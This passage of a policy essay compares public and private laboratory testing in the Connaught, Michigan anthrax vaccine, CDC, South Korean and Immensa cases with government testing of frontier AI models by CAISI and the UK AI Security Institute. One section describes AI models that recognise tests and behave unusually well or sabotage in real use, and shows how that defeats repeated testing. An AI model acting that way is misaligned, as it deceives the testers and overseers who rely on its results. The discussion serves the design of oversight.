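Connaught Laboratories, Canada's best-known public laboratory, mainly made medicines. According to McQuaig's *The public lab that could have helped fight COVID-19 pandemic*, it began during a diphtheria outbreak in 1913, when children were dying because the American treatment cost $25 a dose. John FitzGerald, a Toronto doctor, made his own treatment using a horse in a downtown stable and supplied it to public health services across the country. The University of Toronto gave him laboratory space, and the enterprise became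 Connaught.

Connaught sold vaccines and insulin at or near cost. Leslie Boehm and Gregory Marchildon, health policy scholars at the University of Toronto, wrote in Policy Options in 2021 that Connaught at its height met almost all of Canada's vaccine needs. It expanded production in both world wars, and in the 1960s the World Health Organization asked it to help eliminate smallpox. It covered its own costs and helped fund the university's research.

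By 1972 Connaught's buildings needed a lot of investment, and the university's president decided that the university shouldn't provide it. It sold Connaught to the Canada Development Corporation, a federal body that built up Canadian-controlled companies in the private sector. Private investment came in, prices rose, and critics alleged mismanagement and declining quality. Connaught therefore began to lose its public mission while the federal government still had a stake in it.

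Accounts of the final sale differ. Boehm and Marchildon say the government had sold its whole stake by 1986, while economists who defend the sale say the government agreed to it in 1989. A French drug company now owns what remains.

In late 2020 and early 2021, Canada had to wait for foreign COVID-19 vaccines while the United States and the European Union took steps to protect their own supplies. Boehm and Marchildon called the sale of Connaught "a strategic error". McQuaig quoted the researcher Colleen Fuller, who argued early in the pandemic that a public Connaught could have helped develop a vaccine and guaranteed Canada a supply.

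*Vaccines for the next pandemic* (C.D. Howe Institute, 2022), by Paul Grootendorst and Javad Moradpour of the University of Toronto's pharmacy faculty, was the main reply. They think privatisation was inevitable because tighter safety rules and the risk of lawsuits had raised costs so much that only large companies could spread them over enough doses. They also doubt that a new public agency could develop a vaccine quickly, since most vaccine projects fail and large trials are hard to organise.

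Their strongest argument is that a factory can't be ready for an emergency unless it runs all the time. Staff need constant practice to meet strict and changing standards, and suppliers of key ingredients need regular orders. A public plant would have to run at or near full capacity in normal years. It would need to do this with four technologies, because nobody knows whether the next vaccine will use a whole virus, a protein, a viral vector or genetic material such as mRNA. The agency would then have to find buyers for everything it made.

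In *Resurrecting Connaught Labs not the Answer for Vaccine Self-Sufficiency*, Grootendorst and Moradpour (2022) urged Canada's public health agency to contract with commercial producers rather than revive Connaught Labs. The government could pay for reserve capacity in existing commercial plants, or build a small unit beside one and share its steam and gas. Grootendorst and Moradpour's views are their own, as the C.D. Howe Institute takes no positions on policy.

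The argument is convincing against a factory that stands idle until a pandemic, but Connaught made routine vaccines and insulin every year, and the provinces were regular customers. Boehm and Marchildon want a university-based, non-profit producer that would combine research with making vaccines at cost, and regular production could keep it in practice too. The need for four technologies is harder to answer. A Connaught that had survived on routine vaccines might have had no equipment for mRNA in 2020, and a government would have had to keep paying to modernise it for almost 50 years.

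Fuller's claim about supply is more plausible than the one about inventing a vaccine. A public Connaught with suitable equipment could have made another developer's vaccine under licence. But public ownership might not have been decisive, because governments were holding back vaccines made on their own territory, whoever owned the factories. A private plant in Canada with the right equipment, a licence and a contract to supply Canadians first could have given similar protection. Canada still had to wait for vaccines despite having large commercial vaccine plants in Toronto and Quebec. On this evidence, keeping Connaught would have improved Canada's chances of getting vaccines sooner, but only if governments had also kept investing in it.

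### Michigan's anthrax vaccine

Michigan's state vaccine laboratory had problems before it was sold. From 1970 the state held the only American licence to make anthrax vaccine, and the Defense Department was its main customer for decades. In the early 1990s the laboratory changed its production process several times without telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines. Nobody ran specific studies to confirm that the vaccine was still as good, according to an audit summary held by NCJRS, the US justice department's research library. The FDA didn't inspect the anthrax production room until 1993, and the laboratory was slow to correct many of the faults inspectors found.

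The state renamed the laboratory the Michigan Biologic Products Institute in 1995, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The GAO also reported that in 1997 the FDA found so many manufacturing problems that the institute could have lost its licence. Michigan's legislature approved a sale that year. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that favours privatisation, defended the decision by pointing out that the institute had lost money every year and needed a large amount of new funding.

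The institute stopped production in early 1998 to renovate. That September, the state sold it to a new company, BioPort. The price was $24 million, and the buyers expected an easy profit, according to Hoffman's *Anthrax vaccine lab on verge of winning Pentagon approval*. The Pentagon planned to give all 2.4 million members of the armed forces six shots each, or 14.4 million doses.

BioPort resumed production in 1999 but repeatedly failed FDA inspections. The FDA didn't allow the vaccine's release for routine use until 31 January 2002, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Anthrax Vaccine* (2002). That was about four years after production had stopped and more than three years after the sale. BioPort, the country's only licensed producer, still couldn't release new vaccine in late 2001, when several Americans died of anthrax in what investigators believed was a deliberate attack.

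The Defense Department had no other supplier, so it paid to keep BioPort going. GAO's *Contract Management* (1999) describes the department's large investment in renovating the plant. The department also renegotiated BioPort's contract to give the company more financial help, which led a congressman to request the audit reported in the DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Contracting of Anthrax Vaccine* (2000). GAO's *Contract Management* (2000) warned that BioPort would continue to need assistance. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's argument that a contractor can charge heavily when plans change is stronger when the contractor has no rivals.

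Much of the delay would probably have happened without the sale. The state would have had to renovate the same building, correct the same faults and satisfy the same inspectors while the institute was losing money. BioPort's inexperience or shortage of cash may have added months or years, but the record doesn't show how many. The Pentagon might also have had to subsidise the state instead of BioPort. The surest protection would have been a second licensed producer, or earlier inspections and repairs while the state still owned the plant.

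### Which harms came from ownership and which from regulation

Testing and manufacturing fail in different ways. Test results are easy to send to another recipient, so Ontario could correct its reporting failure with a new regulation within three months. No regulation could have made Michigan's plant produce usable vaccine in that time, because it needed new equipment, trained staff and FDA approval. England's laboratories did tests, but the country lost people, buildings and working relationships that, like a factory's readiness, take years to rebuild.

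Weak regulation explains the delay in Walkerton's warning better than private ownership does. It also helps explain the contamination, which a publicly owned utility failed to notice and ministry inspectors failed to prevent. In Michigan, state employees changed how they made the vaccine without telling the FDA, which was slow to step in. The FDA's stricter enforcement later delayed the supply, but the alternative was to give soldiers a vaccine of uncertain quality.

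Changes of ownership or management themselves did some harm. Ontario's health officials stopped receiving test results automatically, and price competition pushed out the one laboratory that had been reporting Walkerton's results to them. The Pentagon ended up subsidising a private company that it couldn't replace. In England the laboratories only moved from one public body to another, but their new managers had other priorities and the money for public health work wasn't protected. Connaught's prices rose after one public institution sold it to another with a more commercial purpose.

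A government that hands testing to private firms can therefore avoid much of the danger by requiring them to report bad results directly to an authority that can act. Without that requirement, the auditors that American AI companies are hiring under the White House Accord could end up reporting only to their clients, as A&L did. Maintaining emergency capacity costs more, because somebody has to pay every year for staff and equipment that may seem unnecessary. Public ownership alone didn't ensure that funding in England or Michigan.

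## Laboratories in COVID-19 and the limits of the comparison with AI

In early 2020 almost every country needed far more tests than its public laboratories could run. Scientists in the United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom had all designed a test for COVID-19 within a few weeks, so a lack of scientific knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. The countries differed in how soon other laboratories could start testing and how well anybody checked the results.

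### The faulty American test

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has traditionally developed the first test for a new disease and sent it to state and local public health laboratories. In January 2020 the CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. This laboratory wasn't set up to manufacture test kits, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time.

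The CDC had the virus's genetic sequence, which China published on 10 January, but no sample of the virus. To check its test kit it needed artificial viral material, and outside manufacturers couldn't supply any for at least two weeks. The CDC therefore made the material in the same laboratory that was making the kit's ingredients. That laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart, because stray viral material in a kit can cause false positives.

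The FDA authorised the kit on 4 February, and the CDC sent it to 110 public health laboratories. Each laboratory had to verify that the kit worked before using it on patients, and within days some found that they couldn't verify it. CDC scientists concluded in December 2021 that contamination during manufacturing had caused false positives and that a design flaw might have caused others.

The CDC should have caught the fault before it shipped the kits. Its staff used about four different versions of the quality checks, kept in two incompatible document systems, and sent out the kits before finishing the checks. Accounts differ on how much they knew. KQED's *CDC Report*, drawing on an internal review obtained by the broadcaster NPR, reported that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it anyway. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the CDC's own analysis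 concluded that staff noticed the discrepancy only after shipping. The managers above them, who mostly weren't scientists, trusted the laboratory. BuzzFeed News put much of the blame on Congress, past administrations and the CDC's own leaders, who had neglected the agency's laboratories for decades.

The CDC distributed a corrected kit by 28 February, about three weeks after the first one. Until then, only the CDC and the public health laboratories that had verified the original kit could use it. Hospital and university laboratories couldn't easily fill the gap, because emergency rules required them to get the FDA's authorisation for tests they had designed themselves. The FDA didn't relax this requirement until 29 February.

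The CDC still produced its kit faster than it had for earlier diseases, and published enough detail for others to develop their own tests. The verification step also kept laboratories from giving patients unreliable results. But the country had no other test ready when the first one failed. Jay Varma and two other public health experts later described the CDC as a "single point of failure", according to Medical Xpress' *Commentary outlines steps to strengthen US laboratory system and pandemic preparedness* (2023).

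The CDC has since changed some of this. In 2022 it finalised an emergency plan that had still been a draft when the pandemic began, and added instructions for managing laboratories. When mpox spread that year, it brought in five commercial laboratories to expand testing. In 2023 it asked private laboratories and manufacturers what they could contribute to the next outbreak, and created a laboratory centre that reports to the director's office. Three officials of the Association of Public Health Laboratories complained in Scientific American's *CDC's Labs Are Making a Comeback. Now They Need Support* that the centre still wasn't on the CDC's organisational chart in early 2024. The association's members depend on the CDC and would benefit from the extra funding the officials asked for, but the officials were also well placed to notice slow progress.

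### South Korea's ten days

South Korea had its own testing failure in 2015, when a single traveller brought in Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). The disease spread through a private hospital and infected 186 people. At first the national disease control agency ran every test itself. It added 17 local government laboratories on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, by which time the number of patients was starting to fall. The private laboratories had no approved test kits, so they used products sold only for research, and working out which products were accurate took time.

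The government then prepared for the next outbreak by creating an emergency procedure for approving tests, setting up a regular forum with private experts, and revising its infectious disease law to give the agency more authority. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020) reports that the budget for infectious diseases rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, and that about half of the new total went to research and development, including work on test kits.

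*Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes how the country expanded testing in 2020. After the second COVID-19 case on 24 January, the agency passed its test method to local government laboratories, which gave the country a capacity of 2,000 tests a day. It began recruiting private laboratories after only four cases. On 28 January it invited manufacturers to apply for emergency approval, and the next day it published its own method for them to use as a reference.

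To be approved, a company's kit had to perform at least as well as the agency's method. The agency and a professional society of laboratory doctors ran the comparison, and the drug regulator approved the first kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's kit.

The agency also required private laboratories to complete training and analyse artificial samples correctly before they could take part. By 7 February, 47 of them had done so, and national capacity rose to 20,000 tests a day. Eleven days later, the country found a case linked to a church in Daegu. The case led to a large outbreak, and the agency soon began testing about 9,000 church members. It brought in another 31 medical institutions. When a laboratory made errors, officials and private experts visited it to find out why.

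Bringing in the private sector took 10 days, compared with about 60 for Zika in 2016. Park and colleagues attribute the faster response to experience, since the Zika and COVID-19 tests worked on the same principle and the agency could reuse its procedures. They expect a completely new kind of pathogen to take longer. They also think the country would have been much slower if it had needed to import its kits.

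All three work for the agency they praise, and South Korea had a strong biotech industry that many countries lack. The timing is still impressive, because the agency had its private laboratories running before it knew about the Daegu outbreak. In 2015 it added them after MERS was already spreading through hospitals.

When mpox reached South Korea, the agency expected far less demand and left the testing to government laboratories instead of bringing in private ones. The government laboratories used a method developed in house.

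### Britain's new laboratories

Public Health England developed a COVID-19 test in early January 2020. On 8 March it could run 2,100 tests a day, according to evidence submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. A month earlier, South Korea could already run roughly ten times as many per head. British capacity reached 10,949 tests a day on 27 March, but by then the government had stopped most testing outside hospitals. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reported in November 2026 that the inquiry blamed a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity and found that policymakers had little information about how fast the virus was spreading.

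The government responded by building a second laboratory system alongside the existing one. Public health and hospital laboratories continued to test patients. To test the general public, the government worked with companies, universities and hospital trusts to set up "Lighthouse" laboratories that did only COVID-19 tests. It also paid existing private laboratories to do some of the testing.

By September 2021 the network of laboratories testing the public could handle more than 800,000 samples a day, according to UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*. The same report elsewhere gives the network's peak as just over 580,000 a day and doesn't explain the difference. The network ran almost 150 million tests in all. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) puts the total budget for testing, tracing and isolation at £37 billion. That budget covered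 more than laboratories, so it can't be used to work out the price of a test.

Britain therefore showed that a rich country can build an enormous testing system from a small base. But it lacked that capacity in March 2020, when it needed it most. It also had to sign up new laboratories faster than it could inspect them.

### Forty days of wrong results at Immensa

Immensa Health Clinic, one of the private laboratories, tested samples in Wolverhampton for NHS Test and Trace. This government testing programme became part of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) on 1 October 2021.

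A PCR test copies any genetic material from the virus until a machine can detect it, and laboratory staff set the threshold above which a signal counts as positive. Immensa's staff set this threshold wrongly. From 2 September to 12 October 2021, the laboratory ran 417,000 tests and reported about 9,000 positives, whereas UKHSA would have expected about 52,000. UKHSA first estimated that 43,000 people had received a false negative result and later reduced the estimate to about 39,000. Most of these people lived in south-west England.

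Members of the public noticed first. Many people took a rapid test at home, got a positive result and then had a PCR test to confirm it. Normally about 8% of these PCR tests came back negative. *Study-design in pandemics* shows how the national figure rose:

| Week in 2021 | Positive home tests matched to a PCR test | Share with a negative PCR result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 August – 1 September | 29,533 | 8.3% |
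| 2–8 September | 30,597 | 9.7% |
| 9–15 September | 27,547 | 12.6% |
| 16–22 September | 38,187 | 11.5% |
| 23–29 September | 42,442 | 15.4% |
| 30 September – 6 October | 44,568 | 17.7% |
| 7–13 October | 51,741 | 14.3% |
| 14–20 October | 57,394 | 8.1% |

If 8% is the normal rate, about 14,000 more people than usual had a positive home test followed by a negative PCR test in those six weeks. Some of them told journalists. Health officials in Bristol recorded the problem on 8 September, and a council reported it in Swindon on 13 September.

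Test and Trace opened a formal incident over the conflicting results on 22 September but mainly investigated the home tests. An internal review later blamed the "steadfast assumption" that the PCR tests and laboratories couldn't be at fault. Local staff suggested Immensa as a possible cause on 22 September and again on 30 September, because positive results at a test site in Weston-super-Mare had dropped once its samples started going to the laboratory. The investigators found no evidence that anyone followed this up. On 11 October officials used barcodes to trace the conflicting results to Immensa, and they suspended the laboratory the next day.

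The government already had data that could have exposed the error. Test and Trace circulated a daily report that included each laboratory's share of positive results. Immensa's was below 1% on most days, although it jumped to 18.9% in late September. The team responsible looked at delays and unusable samples but didn't actively monitor the share of positives, because it varied with the kind of people tested. That was a good reason to be cautious about small changes, but UKHSA later estimated that about 12% of Immensa's results should have been positive, even after accounting for the mix of people tested.

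*Early detection of variants of concern via funnel plots* found another way to spot the problem, by comparing how fast infections seemed to be spreading in each English region. The South West had fallen below the lower alarm limit by 9 September. This analysis was done after the event, and officials might have taken the alarm for good news. False negatives are hard to catch partly because they look like a real drop in infections.

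The harm is uncertain. ITV News' *Investigators estimate 20 deaths and 55,000 infections linked to blunder in Wolverhampton* (2022) reports the official estimate. *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results*, a peer-reviewed study, estimated the harm by comparing the worst-affected areas with similar places. The epidemiologist Deepti Gurdasani estimated up to 200,000 extra infections and more than 1,000 deaths, according to the Good Law Project, a campaign group that sued the government over the failure. The official estimate and Gurdasani's differ more in the death rate than in the number of infections. The official estimate implies one death per 2,750 infections, and Gurdasani's implies about one per 200.

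UKHSA concluded that no single action by Test and Trace would have prevented Immensa's mistake. The investigation panel consisted of UKHSA employees who had not worked on the testing programme, advised by two outsiders. The panel also acknowledged missed opportunities. In its first contract, Immensa had tested samples in Wolverhampton for months without completing the government's quality review. In March 2021 Public Health Wales warned of suspicious results from the laboratory, in that case too many positives. Test and Trace asked Immensa about it and forwarded the company's answer without adding its own analysis. Each Lighthouse laboratory had an outside virologist to advise it and question its work, but Immensa didn't.

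British law didn't require laboratories to be accredited, and Test and Trace had no plan to require accreditation after the first wave. The investigators recommended that UKHSA require it by default. The Royal College of Pathologists (2022) agreed that accreditation was critically important. Accreditation might not have prevented the wrong threshold, but an assessor would have visited the laboratory, which nobody from Test and Trace did before hiring it.

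### Checks, spare suppliers and rules

The American and British failures were almost opposites. The United States had good checks, because every public health laboratory tried out the kit before using it, but it had no other supplier. Britain had plenty of suppliers, but officials didn't check Immensa's results closely enough to know that they should suspend it. They could do so without causing a shortage, because Immensa ran about 10,000 of the network's roughly 400,000 tests a day, and the network had room for twice as many.

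South Korea had several manufacturers, dozens of laboratories and a public agency that compared the work of all of them with its own. It had also decided in advance how to approve a new test. The CDC's emergency plans did not cover developing test kits, so the lead scientist had to write the procedures while making the kit. British officials designed a quality review in the first months of the pandemic and hardly changed it for a year and a half.

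Three countries are too few to prove that these features cause success, and only one had all of them. South Korea's recent experience with MERS may explain both its preparations and how seriously it took the first few infections. Still, it is easy to see how having or lacking these features affected testing in each country. The evidence doesn't favour purely public or purely private testing, since the CDC's failure happened in a government laboratory and Immensa's in a private one. The South Korean agency did well by keeping enough in-house expertise to judge the companies it relied on.

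The case for applying this to AI depends on whether AI testing is similar enough, and in several respects it isn't.

### Who holds the sample

A laboratory that doubts a result can test the swab again or send part of it to another laboratory. Government AI testers usually can't do this with a closed model, because the developer decides which version they see and when their access ends. A public team with excellent staff and computers could still be unable to check a private tester's results.

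In the United States, the CDC lacked a sample of the virus, and its hurried substitute may have contaminated its test kits. An AI tester without access to the real model might similarly have to experiment on an open-weight model and hope that the two behave alike. Governments therefore need to settle access before an emergency, by contract or by law, as the EU has tried to do. The laboratory comparison works well for open-weight models, since any number of testers can download identical copies.

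Testers also need an equivalent of the barcode that led officials to Immensa, because a developer may update a model several times between testing and release. One solution is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters that changes if anyone alters them. The developer could give testers the hash during testing and again at release, so they could tell whether customers were getting the version they had examined. Testers would need a way to confirm that the hash was genuine, and they would also have to record the instructions and filters the developer adds around the model.

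### Unsettled methods that soon go out of date

PCR was a mature technology long before COVID-19. Immensa's staff set the wrong threshold for a positive result, but experts agreed on what it should have been. AI testers have no such agreed threshold, and a model may score low only because they didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities.

South Korea's approval rule could still work for some AI tests, because it didn't require a perfect test, only a comparison between each private kit and the agency's own method. A government could give its own team and a private tester the same model, and reject the private tester if it brought out much less of the model's ability. The government would have to check that the answers weren't in the model's training data. The rule also works only for tests of ability, because when two teams disagree about how often a model lies, the higher figure isn't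 necessarily more accurate.

South Korean laboratories had to analyse artificial samples. This is also a useful precedent for checking AI testers by giving them models with planted abilities.

A stock of finished AI tests would lose its value much faster than a stock of COVID-19 test kits. Park and colleagues warn that a mutation can make existing virus tests useless, but laboratories used the CDC's corrected kit for more than a year. Six AI developers might release two dozen frontier models in that time.

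Rules about who does what should last longer, because they don't depend on which model comes out next. South Korea cut 60 days to 10 largely because it already knew how to invite applications, compare products and train laboratories. An AI version would state in advance who may test a new model, who receives a bad result and how quickly, and who can suspend a tester. British officials kept using an emergency shortcut long after they could have visited laboratories in person, which suggests that somebody should still review the rules every few months.

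### Models that recognise a test

A virus doesn't react to being tested, but an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes remarked that it thought someone was testing it. A model that detects a test might behave unusually well, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task.

Collecting more data, the usual remedy, may not work if a model can detect tests. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in every 1,000 real uses. If it behaves the same way in tests, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the sabotage. If it detects nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, the tester needs about 30,000. If it detects every test and behaves well in all of them, more attempts will not reveal the sabotage.

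Sending the same test to a second laboratory, the standard check in public health, wouldn't help much here either, because the model could fool both testers in the same way. The second tester would need a different approach, such as white-box testing or disguising the test as ordinary work. Human organisations can also behave better than usual during inspections, which is partly why the people who re-checked factory pollution in Gujarat arrived unannounced.

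The Immensa case suggests another approach, which is to check test results against independent evidence. Immensa's error was discovered because people also had results from a different kind of test, which was cheaper and less accurate than PCR but independent of the company. For AI, the independent evidence could come from records of how a model behaves with real customers, security companies that investigate attacks, or users' complaints. If a model passed a safety test for hacking and security companies then found it breaking into networks, testers would have to consider that the test was wrong.

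Somebody also has to combine the evidence from different sources. In Britain the government held the home test results, the PCR results and the daily laboratory figures, but different teams managed them. A public AI body that received both incident reports and test results would be more likely to spot a contradiction than a tester that moved on to the next model after finishing its report. This seems even more important for AI than for laboratories, because when a model deceives its testers, the deception may become apparent only in real use.

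### Few developers, few results

Immensa ran about 10,000 tests a day, enough for a single day's figures to look suspicious. It should have found more than 1,200 positives a day, but it reported an average of about 220. AI testing produces far fewer results. Suppose one frontier model in ten has some dangerous ability, and a tester examines four models in a year. Even a perfect tester would have a 66% chance of finding nothing wrong with any of them (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), so four clean reports in a row would be almost no help in judging whether the tester is any good.

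A supervisor of AI testers therefore couldn't rely on statistics and would have to repeat individual tests in depth. That requires more skill per test than the UK's daily monitoring did. But there are far fewer tests to repeat, so the supervisor needs a small expert team, not something on the scale of the Lighthouse laboratories. In this respect AI testing is more like mpox testing in South Korea, which the government did in its own laboratories because the number of cases was modest and the results had to be accurate.

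Spare suppliers are also harder to find in AI testing. South Korea invited about 20 biotech companies to its first meeting on test kits, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and most of them work with the same few developers. A government with only one qualified AI tester would find it much harder to suspend that tester than Britain found it to suspend Immensa, and might accept poor work instead. A public team would add another supplier, even if private firms did most of the testing.

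The small number of companies also makes pressure on testers more likely. Immensa had no reason to prefer negative results, and as far as anyone knows its staff made an honest mistake. Private AI testers have clients to please, so checks designed to catch careless laboratories may be too weak for them.

### Secret results

The people Immensa misled had both test results, so they could see that something was wrong and tell their doctors, their councils and the newspapers. When testers examine whether a model can help build a weapon, the result may reach only the testers, the developer and a few officials, so nobody else would have the information to object if it were wrong.

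Governments would have to keep some AI tests secret. South Korea's agency published its complete COVID-19 test method within days of the first case, and companies used it to make better kits. But a government that published its tests of whether AI can help people make weapons would help terrorists as well as other testers, and developers could train their models on the questions. The openness that worked well in 2020 suits general methods and harmless tests much better than the most dangerous tests.

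If tests are secret, the public can't notice errors as it did with Immensa, so a second group with the right clearances would have to check the results. It would need the raw records, because a summary from the first tester could contain the same mistake. It would also need a legal right to receive bad results directly, so that they wouldn't reach only the client, as happened at Walkerton.

Even then, the government could publish some figures without helping attackers. The weekly statistics on conflicting COVID-19 test results contained no private medical information, yet they showed that something had gone wrong in England in September 2021. An AI testing body could similarly report how many models it had examined, how many tests a second team had repeated and how often the two teams disagreed. If they never disagreed, outsiders could at least question whether the second team had checked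 thoroughly.

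## Whether a government tester stays independent

The CDC and Immensa made honest mistakes. A government AI tester might also come under pressure to find fewer problems than it should, or to keep quiet about the ones it finds. The pressure can come from the companies whose models it tests or from the ministers it works for, and protection against one doesn't necessarily help with the other.

A tester is independent of developers if a company can't punish it for a bad result, for example by withdrawing access to models, ending joint research or later refusing to hire its staff. In its 2024 post on early lessons, the AI Security Institute argued that outside testers often have legitimacy because they have no conflicts of interest, including over which risks to test for. The same post described a tester as a "constructive partner" to developers. A tester can be both, but being a partner gives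 it more to lose from a harsh report.

A government tester should have only limited independence from ministers. Voters elect governments to set priorities, so a minister may reasonably tell a public body to study cyberattacks rather than bias. But the minister shouldn't be able to influence the results of the cyberattack tests, for example by replacing the director or threatening to cut the budget.

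A tester can reach an honest result and still need permission to share it outside government. Weapons tests need some secrecy, but whoever decides how much may also want to hide a result for reasons unrelated to weapons.

### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the Trump administration hired Collin Burns to direct the US centre, then still called CAISI, and dismissed him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, had moved the other way, joining Anthropic in 2025. A director who comes from a developer may have a conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about their old employer. If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost his job over the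 government's dispute with one company, which is a poor way to protect a tester's independence from the government or developers.

His successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Fall gave no public reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

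In June, between these two departures, the centre's public reports stopped. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on what leading models can do. NIST still published its draft guide on measuring uplift in November, but readers can't learn from a guide to methods whether a particular model is dangerous.

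Outsiders have had little success finding out more. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new federal process for AI safety were confidential. That month, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

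The centre also moved closer to the White House. According to an October Reuters story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two officials about six months earlier to co-manage it: the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The plan for three senior officials to report to the two men followed in October, and news that staff were reporting informally came in November. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

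Others thought the move could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its budget, which is $10 million a year. That view has some merit, because an independent tester isn't much use if nobody consults it. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, the centre did not play a leading part. It was also missing from the list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a White House programme from July for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

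However, influence of this kind depends on who holds office. On 19 November the White House confirmed that Cairncross was leaving. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) reports that White House officials said he had been forced out, though two other sources called the departure amicable. His office also refused to release the testing documents. An informal arrangement makes this dependence on officeholders worse, because Congress can't easily tell whom to question if a finding disappears.

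Judging by evidence from 2026, CAISI has little independence from the White House and little freedom to publish. Its independence from developers is harder to judge. It relies on voluntary agreements with them, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps because the company finds its tests useful or because it finds them undemanding. Nobody has shown that the centre softened a result, but outsiders could check only by reading its reports.

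### AISI and the ministry it belongs to

Britain's institute has been more stable, though its legal position is no stronger. Ministers set it up in 2023 without legislation, and it is part of the science and technology department, so its staff answer to a minister. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts two changes to the institute's mandate in its first 15 months. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they also narrowed its focus to national security and left bias, discrimination and wider social harms out of its remit.

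Ministers made this change openly, and it affected the institute's research topics, not its findings. Some social research continued, and the AI Security Institute has since published a large study in *Science* on how AI models persuade people. But a body whose remit ministers can change by announcement will be wary of starting a five-year study that the next minister may dislike.

The department also seeks agreements with the companies its institute tests. On the day it renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July 2025 it signed another with OpenAI, which covered sharing technical information with the institute and possible investment in data centres. A harsh report about a model could therefore embarrass a minister who is trying to attract its developer. There is no public evidence that this has affected a result, but a tester outside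 the department wouldn't face the problem in the same form.

### Seventeen days without access

AISI can't require a company to hand over a model. On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to the institute. The reason became clearer two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and called it the policy for every new frontier model.

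On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first report of the request. Mythos 5.1 had already been out for at least 15 days when the request was first reported, so the institute went without that model for a month or more.

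Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew a similar lesson and suggested that the institute put more effort into work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British testing firms grow. Helping those firms would create a conflict of interest if the institute later had to judge them.

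Voluntary access had worked for nearly three years, so developers don't necessarily drop a public tester as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A foreign government caused the interruption, and a friendlier relationship with Anthropic probably wouldn't have prevented it. Rost also points out that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. In September people found out partly because Anthropic's announcement had limited the model to American organisations.

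### Joint research and shared staff

AISI also does research with companies whose models it tests. Its memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind includes joint work on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. Such projects can give the institute's scientists data and methods that no outsider could get, and published research helps other testers too. But the institute's independence is at risk when the same people write a paper with a company and test its model soon after. The institute could reduce this risk by using separate teams for joint research and testing, and by publishing the terms of each agreement.

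Staff also link AISI to the developers it tests. Several of its senior people came from developers, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute needs their experience because people who have trained frontier models know where to look for problems. Moves from AISI to developers are more worrying. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector, so a tester who wants a big raise will probably look to the companies being tested. British civil servants can face restrictions on new jobs for up to two years after they leave, but a long ban would also make it harder to recruit them.

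The institute's results don't suggest that companies control it. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and its testers have caught AI agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. Still, it is fairly easy to tell a company about a flaw it can fix before launch. Reporting publicly that a company had released a model with a serious flaw still in it would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

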